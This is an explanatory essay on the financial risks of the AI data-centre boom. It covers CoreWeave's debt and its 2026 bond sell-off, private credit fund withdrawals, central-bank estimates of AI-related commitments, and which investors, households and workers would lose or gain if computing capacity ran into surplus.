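CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $104 billion in June. The backlog is 2.8 times the company's debt, but CoreWeave has to spend much more to earn it. At the third quarter's rate, working through the backlog would take nine years, but the average contract lasts about five. The company had arranged more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but had only about 1.7 gigawatts running. Bringing the rest into use depends on grid connections, buildings and chips that it may not have yet.

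Two customers provided 30 and 24 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter, or nearly $2 billion between them. A year earlier, a single customer had provided 67 per cent. CoreWeave identifies customers in the filing only by letters, which it can reassign from one period to the next, so the customer at 24 per cent is not necessarily the one that had provided 67 per cent. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024, and OpenAI and Meta signed contracts worth many billions of dollars in 2025.

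CoreWeave has become less dependent on a single customer. By the end of 2025 no customer accounted for more than 35 per cent of its backlog, compared with 85 per cent for the largest at the start of that year. Losing one customer would therefore do less damage, but the wider mix gives less protection against a general fall in demand, because the big customers are all in the same business.

### The sell-off of October 2026

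In April 2026 CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of unsecured bonds paying 9.75 per cent interest, after increasing the size of the sale. On Wednesday 14 October they were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer at that price would earn more than 15 per cent a year if CoreWeave paid in full. The next day the yield passed 16 per cent, which implies a price of about 79 cents. The company's shares fell 15.5 per cent on the Wednesday and over 40 per cent in October, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

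Nobody has found a single clear cause. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, thought rising interest rates might have contributed, since unexpectedly high inflation figures that Wednesday briefly pushed the ten-year US government bond yield above 5.3 per cent. But rates can explain only a small part of the fall. Junk bonds, those rated below investment grade, yielded an average of 8.41 per cent that day, an 18-month high but far below CoreWeave's yield, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Investors were mostly worried about CoreWeave itself. Craig Manchuck, a bond fund manager, told MarketWatch they feared the company had borrowed too much too fast and might be unable to raise more.

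Investors' fear could raise interest rates for these companies and so help bring about what investors were afraid of. A company that borrows to buy chips can make money if it pays 8 per cent interest and lose money at 15 per cent, even if its customers pay every bill. "You can't refinance it at 15%," said David Royal, the investment chief at the financial firm Thrivent, about companies with short-term debt.

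Credit-default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default, gave a similar warning. At the end of June, five years of protection on CoreWeave cost about 5.5 per cent of the insured sum each year. By 15 October it cost around 10 per cent, which BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) translated into a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years. That result depends on how much lenders would lose in a default. If *s* is the yearly price of protection and *L* is the share of their money they would lose,

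chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5*s*/*L*)

With *s* at 10 per cent, the chance of default is 63 per cent if lenders would lose half their money, and 46 per cent if they would lose four-fifths. Both figures are probably too high as forecasts, because the insurance sellers also charge for taking the risk.

The cost of default protection on Meta and Oracle also rose sharply, and investors demanded yields of up to 7.2 per cent on investment-grade bonds for American data centre projects, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Wallstreetcn. The main index of semiconductor shares fell for six days in a row. It is hard to say how much of this CoreWeave caused, since worries about AI spending and interest rates affected all of them. The junk bond market as a whole held up fairly well. The day before Wednesday's fall, its average yield was only 3.16 percentage points above government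 bonds, compared with 12.67 points for bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale. CoreWeave was rated higher, in the B category, but its bonds were trading more like CCC debt.

### CoreWeave's reply and its results in November

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff during the sell-off that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company and act irrationally. The company told MarketWatch that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations".

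CoreWeave's results on 10 November gave investors some reason to believe him. Revenue was 168 per cent higher than a year before and above analysts' forecasts, and the shares rose more than 7 per cent in after-hours trading. But its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that at current yields the parent company would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027. Instead, it was preparing a loan secured on customer contracts, at an expected interest rate of 7–7.5 per cent. That was about half the yield on its junk bonds, so their prices had evidently not recovered much.

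CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, more than $3 billion of it for equipment already running. Customers who pay early are in effect lending to CoreWeave, and may ask for no more than a discount in return. Their willingness to do this suggests they badly want the computing. CoreWeave still needed other money, because it planned capital spending of $37–39 billion for 2026.

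The rental market has so far helped the company. Intrator said in August that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). In November management said prices for its Hopper chips and the generation before them had risen 30–50 per cent since the second quarter. These are the company's own statements, but they agree with the rise in H100 rents that independent indexes recorded. If rents in the earlier example rose 30 per cent on renewal instead of halving, the neocloud would have $17 million left over in each of the last two years. But the company is describing a shortage, which new supply could end.

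Take-or-pay contracts are the best reason to think CoreWeave could survive the future Cuban described. If a breakthrough in 2027 left its chips idle, a customer whose contract ran until 2031 would still have to pay for them until then, and CoreWeave could use the money to pay down its loans.

Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy, until April 2032, the computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. The agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, helps CoreWeave but is small compared with its debt.

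This protection depends on the customer's ability to pay. Meta and Microsoft could afford to pay for chips they did not need. OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its losses, and a glut that left CoreWeave's chips idle might also make those investors less willing to fund it. A customer in trouble could ask for a lower price, and CoreWeave might agree, because suing one of its largest customers would take years, while CoreWeave's own loan payments would fall due every few months.

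### Data centres without a tenant

CoreWeave generally has a customer before it buys chips, but some property developers build a data centre before they have a tenant. They often use a construction loan that falls due within a few years, and expect to replace it with cheaper long-term debt once a tenant signs. If no tenant signs, the developer has no rent and may be unable to refinance the loan.

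Alex Davis, chief executive of the investment firm Disruptive, told his investors in December 2025 that he expected a "significant financing crisis" among speculative data-centre developers in 2027 or 2028. Roytburg (2025) reported in *An AI super-bull who just backed the Nvidia-Groq deal warns* that Davis argued hyperscalers would own their data centres, leaving "speculative landlords" without enough tenants. Davis remained enthusiastic about AI, did not expect demand for it to disappear, and had invested in the chip designer Groq. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets against neoclouds and former crypto miners, also thought the profits would come from what the chips produce, not from housing them.

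Davis did not name any companies. Roytburg suggested that the large landlords Digital Realty and Equinix were obvious candidates, though both have many existing tenants. Digital Realty replied that it was a long-term partner to the hyperscalers and focused on locations that customers could not easily replace.

The hyperscalers still rent a great deal of space, and very little stood vacant in the main American markets in the first half of 2026. A developer with a finished building and a working power connection should have had little trouble finding a tenant. Many of the Chinese developers who built first found no tenants, but they had chosen poor sites or the wrong chips.

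Davis's forecast looks strongest on financing, because raising money has become harder. Firmus, an Australian data centre operator backed by Nvidia, delayed its stock market listing in October. A developer that has to refinance in 2027 may face much higher interest than it planned for. On a $1 billion loan, each extra percentage point costs $10 million a year. Rent can help cover that, but only if the building has a tenant.

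If the breakthrough Cuban describes happened, developers without tenants would be in trouble before CoreWeave. CoreWeave's customers would still owe it money under their contracts, while those developers would be looking for their first customers in a market that needed less space.

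## Who would lose most: private funds or the wider public

The private credit firm Cuban mentioned to Calacanis, "Owl Capital" in the transcript, is almost certainly Blue Owl. On 2 July 2026, 18 days before *All-In* released the interview, Blue Owl told investors in two of its credit funds that it would again return only part of the money they had asked for.

These funds make loans that last for years but let investors ask for their money back every quarter. They can't demand early repayment from borrowers, so they cap withdrawals. Blue Owl's limit is 5 per cent of a fund's shares per quarter. The table combines figures from TMTPost's *身处私募信贷风暴中心，Blue Owl再度限制基金赎回* and 杨's *私募信贷赎回潮未退！Blue Owl再遭巨额赎回，连续两个季度限制提款*. The fourth row assumes that Blue Owl paid out exactly 5 per cent.

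| | Blue Owl Credit Income | Blue Owl Technology Income |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal requests, first quarter | $4.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Withdrawal requests, second quarter | $3.6bn | $1.1bn |
| Share of the fund requested, second quarter | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Part of those requests it could meet | 27% | 13% |
| Cash and available borrowing, end of May | $11.6bn | $1.3bn |

杨 attributed the pressure to Blue Owl's heavy lending to software companies. Investors were worried that AI would work well enough to take those companies' customers, not that data centres would go unused. Investors don't have to give reasons for leaving, so nobody can divide the requests exactly by cause, but lending to data centres seems to have played a small part at most.

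Blue Owl said most of the second-quarter withdrawal requests came from people who had asked before. About 90 per cent of investors in the larger fund had stayed, and the fund had not needed to sell loans to pay those who left. Apollo, Ares, BlackRock, Blackstone and Cliffwater had also limited withdrawals for two quarters in a row. Requests at Blue Owl's flagship fund fell again in the third quarter, according to KSL's *Blue Owl flagship fund withdrawal requests slow as private credit turmoil eases*. But in November the Federal Reserve found that funds of this type were still limiting withdrawals and losing more money than they took in, according to Yicai's summary of its report.

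Cuban was therefore right that private credit was in trouble, though that trouble is weak evidence about data centres. Private funds mostly manage other people's money. Blue Owl sells shares in these two funds largely to well-off individuals through financial advisers, and those investors have to wait for their money.

### Venture capital and private equity

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, and most of the money now goes to AI. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. AI companies received around 80 per cent of it, up from about half in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo together raised $188 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total. Cuban's description of the funds as "going all in" is fair. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail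 and the profits from a few to cover the losses, but this works badly if the largest investments all fail for the same reason.

However, much of this "venture" money doesn't come from venture funds. OpenAI had raised $110 billion shortly before Cuban's separate interview with Alex Kantrowitz in April. Amazon promised $50 billion of that, and Nvidia and the Japanese company SoftBank promised $30 billion each. All three are listed on stock markets, so anyone with a broad index fund has a small indirect stake in OpenAI.

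Venture funds might not lose much from a surplus of computing. They mostly own companies that rent chips, and those companies would pay less. The funds at greatest risk own developers with long computing contracts. Those developers would keep paying the old price while new rivals paid the lower one. OpenAI, which has reportedly committed $300 billion to Oracle, is the obvious example.

Private equity funds have a more direct stake in data centres. They buy established companies, including data centre operators. Blackstone bought QTS for about $10 billion in 2021, and in 2024 it led the purchase of the Asian operator AirTrunk for about 24 billion Australian dollars. Private equity funds usually borrow a lot of the money for their purchases, which magnifies losses. If a fund buys a $10 billion company with $4 billion of its investors' money and $6 billion of debt, a 30 per cent fall in the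 company's value wipes out three-quarters of the investors' stake.

Those investors include pension funds, insurers and universities. CPP Investments, which manages the money behind Canada's national pension scheme, bought 12 per cent of AirTrunk alongside Blackstone. A loss on AirTrunk would fall on both a private fund, as Cuban predicted, and a pension scheme with millions of members.

### What the central banks counted

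The Federal Reserve's report of 13 November 2026 gives a better idea of how far the risk has spread. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times the total for 2023. Lichtenberg reported that such borrowing made up about 31 per cent of investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of this debt was outstanding in public markets. That figure excludes private loans, which are harder to count.

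The Fed also counted promises that companies do not record as debt. Seven large technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also made at least $2 trillion of other commitments, including take-or-pay contracts and guarantees like Meta's at Hyperion.

Two other central banks published totals later that month. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the European Central Bank's figure in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. EconoTimes (2026) reported the Bank of England's in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, and Faisal (2026) named the companies in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

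| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Commitments not recorded as debt | Over $3tn |
| European Central Bank | The same seven and Anthropic | Commitments not recorded as debt | Over $4tn |
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Debt and other commitments together | Just over $4tn |

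Adding these totals would count the same promises two or three times, because five companies are on all three lists. Even one central bank's figures for debt, commitments and bank lending overlap. Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion from a private credit fund, which borrowed $3 billion of that from a bank. A hyperscaler has agreed to pay $15 billion in rent over 15 years. The lease, the loan to the developer and the bank's loan to the fund add up to $26 billion, though all three concern the same $10 billion building.

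If the building became useless but the hyperscaler kept paying, the hyperscaler's shareholders would bear the loss and the lenders would be repaid. If the hyperscaler could not pay, the developer would lose its $2 billion, the fund $5 billion and the bank up to $3 billion. The totals therefore do not measure the losses. In addition, most of the commitments are payments for computing or space that the companies may use profitably, and the Fed did not discount payments due many years from now.

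The Fed found that the largest American bank groups had nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit and utilities. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed lists mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, high-yield bond funds, private debt funds and banks among those that might bear losses if the boom reverses. High-yield funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds, such as Blue Owl's two, that lend mainly to private companies) hold the riskier debt.

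This supports Cuban's view of who is taking the biggest risks. But it undermines his distinction between private money and the public's, because several kinds of institution on the list hold ordinary savers' money. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that complex financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A fund may then have to pay more to borrow simply because lenders can't tell whether it owns bad loans.

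### Shares and household wealth

For most households, share prices matter more than any of this debt. Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70 per cent of a year's GDP, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. People who felt poorer would spend less, which she thought could cut GDP growth by two percentage points even before companies reduced their investment.

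A surplus of data centres would not necessarily cause such a crash. Gopinath was considering a fall across the whole market, but a surplus would make computing cheaper, which would help the many listed companies that buy it. Her figure is better read as the size of the losses in a very bad outcome than as the cost of a surplus.

Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices partly recovered the following week. Nvidia led the swings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November, so concerns about spare capacity were not the only possible cause. The Bank of England said the recent moves had had little effect on wider financial markets. Cuban could fairly point out that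 investors lost a fifth of Gopinath's sum in a week without a financial crisis.

The way Americans divide share ownership also helps his case. The Fed's household accounts show that the richest tenth own nearly 90 per cent of household shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half own about 1 per cent. If households lost $20 trillion in those proportions, the average loss would be:

- about $3,000 for a household in the poorer half
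- about $45,000 for a household in the next 40 per cent
- about $1.3 million for a household in the richest tenth.

The very rich raise the last average. The middle figure is probably too low, because the accounts list workplace pensions separately and those are spread more evenly. So for about half of Americans, Cuban is nearly right about the direct loss of wealth. But $45,000 is a lot of money to a middle-class family, especially one close to retirement.

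### Pensions, insurance and jobs

A worker with an American 401(k) plan, a retirement account invested mainly in funds, bears any loss personally. A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so a loss falls first on the employer. For teachers and police officers, the employer is a state or city, which may have to raise taxes or cut services to pay more into the pension fund.

Private investments would account for only part of the losses. A fairly typical American public pension fund might have 45 per cent of its money in listed shares, 14 per cent in private equity and venture capital and 4 per cent in private credit. In a severe crash, the shares might lose 40 per cent of their value, the private equity and venture capital 30 per cent and the private credit 10 per cent. If its other assets held their value, the fund would lose 22.6 per cent, of which 18 percentage points would come from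 listed shares. Even if the private investments lost twice as much, the fund would still lose more on its shares.

Life insurers have less room for losses because they owe fixed sums to policyholders. An insurer with $10 of capital for every $100 of assets would lose a quarter of its capital if it had put $5 of those assets into data-centre debt and the debt lost half its value. The insurer's shareholders would take that loss first. If the insurer failed, state schemes would protect most policyholders up to a limit, often $250,000 for an annuity. According to Yicai's summary, the Fed found that life insurers' borrowing relative to capital was near the top of its historical range.

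Job losses are the biggest problem for Cuban's claim. After the dot-com crash, American unemployment rose from 3.9 per cent in December 2000 to 6.3 per cent in June 2003, though the September 2001 attacks and other troubles also contributed to the rise. The same increase today would put about 4 million people out of work, many of whom own no shares. A household that loses its main income can suffer more than an investor who loses half of a large portfolio.

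A cut in data-centre spending would affect the economy directly too. If four of the hyperscalers halved the spending they plan for this year, the cut would equal about 1 per cent of American GDP. American production would fall by less, perhaps half as much, because many of the chips and other equipment are imported. This probably would not cause a deep recession on its own, but it could if share prices also fell.

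Households may already be paying for the boom through higher interest rates. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says AI investment could push up real interest rates around the world, because it adds to the demand for capital. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers alone will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of the world's investment-grade issuance. If companies stopped building data centres, borrowing might become cheaper for everyone else, including people with mortgages. That would offset some of the harm, though not for people who had just lost their jobs.

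### The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic

Cuban thought this boom was safer than the last mainly because the money was private. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, and Anthropic have since gone public. Anthropic's offering on 19 November was the largest ever, the Associated Press reported. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

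These listings weaken Cuban's argument, but less than one might expect from the sums involved. Anthropic's main offering included only about 5 per cent of the company's shares. Founders, employees and earlier investors still owned most of the rest. Many index funds buy shares in proportion to the number available for trading, so at first they would own much less of Anthropic than if they bought in proportion to its total value.

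That can change quickly. Early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, but then venture funds can pass their risk to pension funds and individual savers at the market price. If a glut came in 2028, the public might own a large part of what private funds held when Cuban spoke to Calacanis in July. Some venture funds could then make a profit despite the glut.

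The public also had a stake in Anthropic before the offering, through Alphabet and Amazon, which both own part of it. Lichtenberg noted that gains in the value of those holdings have raised the two companies' reported profits. A fall in Anthropic's shares would reverse some of those gains.

Neither company is much like the dot-com firms Cuban remembers, which went public with no revenue. Anthropic has tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Cuban is therefore still right about the quality of the companies, but his point about private money is out of date.

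### Why losses might not spread

Cuban has good evidence that a crash would be less dangerous than the one in 2008. The hyperscalers make enough profit to pay for many unused buildings without defaulting. The Fed said the hyperscalers might also absorb the losses of weaker companies they have promised to support, according to EconoTimes. This would protect lenders at the expense of the hyperscalers' shareholders, including people with pensions and index funds.

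The banks look well prepared. The Fed called the American banking system sound and resilient, and banks reported capital near record levels. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed estimated that 22 large banks could lose more than $550 billion in a severe recession and still meet their minimum requirements. If the largest banks lost a tenth of their nearly $1 trillion of AI-related exposure, they would lose about $100 billion, less than a fifth of the stress-test loss. Much of the exposure is to large companies that are unlikely to default. But in a real recession, banks would also lose money on mortgages, credit cards and offices, so they could not use all their spare capital to cover AI losses.

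The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also finds that European banks have no large direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets. It adds that they could still be hurt through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. A fund that has borrowed from a bank might have to sell good assets quickly to repay it, pushing down prices for investors who own nothing connected to AI.

The European Central Bank also compared the boom with the years before 2008, when banks kept risky assets in separate vehicles off their own books. In December 2007 Citigroup said it would take back $49 billion of such assets, partly to avoid fire sales. The ECB thinks the debt behind the AI build-out could similarly end up on hyperscalers' balance sheets if their earnings disappoint, but gradually. Citigroup depended on short-term funding that could disappear within days, whereas a lease lets a hyperscaler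 spread its payments over many years.

Households are also in better shape than in 2008. The Fed found that household debt relative to GDP was below its historical median and that most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes. But late payments on car loans were unusually common, so some families would struggle in even a mild recession.

### The likely losers, in order

How far Cuban is right depends mostly on how bad the surplus is. In a mild surplus, for example, a fifth of computing capacity would stand idle for two years and chip rental prices would fall by a third, but the large AI developers could still pay their bills. In a severe one, half the capacity would be idle, rental prices would fall much further, investors would stop funding unprofitable developers, and share prices would fall as they did after 2000. The table ranks the groups by the proportion of their investment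 they would probably lose. The order is a judgement, and the groups overlap.

| Rank | Mild surplus | Severe surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shareholders of neoclouds and of developers without tenants | Shareholders of neoclouds and of developers without tenants |
| 2 | Lenders to those companies who have no strong guarantee | Venture funds that own AI developers with long computing contracts |
| 3 | Shareholders of chip makers | Lenders with no strong guarantee, including high-yield funds and some life insurers |
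| 4 | Shareholders of hyperscalers | Shareholders of chip makers and hyperscalers, including pension and index funds |
| 5 | Venture funds, some of which would gain | Large banks |

In the mild case, rents would fall by more than the 31 per cent that the neocloud in the earlier loan example could survive, so it would fail. Companies like CoreWeave would be in less danger if their customers kept paying under long contracts. Nvidia's shareholders would suffer more than Microsoft's, because customers can stop ordering chips much faster than they can leave Microsoft. Most households would notice little, apart from those of construction workers and perhaps electricity customers near the largest sites. Cuban would be broadly right, though venture capital would not be among the worst hit.

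In the severe case, private investors would still lose the largest share of their money, and some lenders might recover very little, as Global Crossing's did. But the wider public would lose far more in dollars. If Anthropic became worthless after its first day of trading and OpenAI lost its entire spring valuation of about $850 billion, their owners would lose $2.6 trillion. If lenders also lost half of the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt, a very pessimistic assumption because much of that debt comes from the hyperscalers, the combined loss would be about $3.2 trillion. That is less than a sixth of Gopinath's $20 trillion for American households.

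The ranking covers only investment losses, so it leaves out workers who own no shares but could lose their jobs. In a severe surplus of data centres, job losses would be the main way the crash reached poorer Americans. Cuban did not mention them when he said who would be hurt.

### Who would gain from cheap computing

If an H100 stays in use but rents for $1.50 an hour instead of $3, the owner loses $1.50 an hour and the customer saves the same amount. No one benefits from an idle chip. The total cost to the economy would therefore be much smaller if owners rented out their spare capacity cheaply than if they switched it off.

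Companies that use a lot of computing and have not signed long contracts would gain the most. A start-up spending $10 million a year on renting chips would save $5 million if rents halved, which it could spend on more staff or experiments. University researchers, who often can't compete with AI companies for chips, would find them much easier to get. Cuban's AI companies would probably gain too, unless cheap computing attracted too many competitors.

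Companies with cash could buy chips, buildings and grid connections from failed owners for far less than they cost originally. Some buyers might be hyperscalers, which would lose on the data centres they had already built but gain on the ones they bought. Apple could benefit without buying any data centres, by negotiating lower prices for the models it uses.

Ordinary users would gain from cheaper or better AI services, as internet users did after the telecoms crash. A person who kept their job and had little invested in shares could easily end up better off. People who had to sell investments during an AI crash to fund their retirement would have the least chance to benefit, even if the companies in their pension funds eventually recovered.
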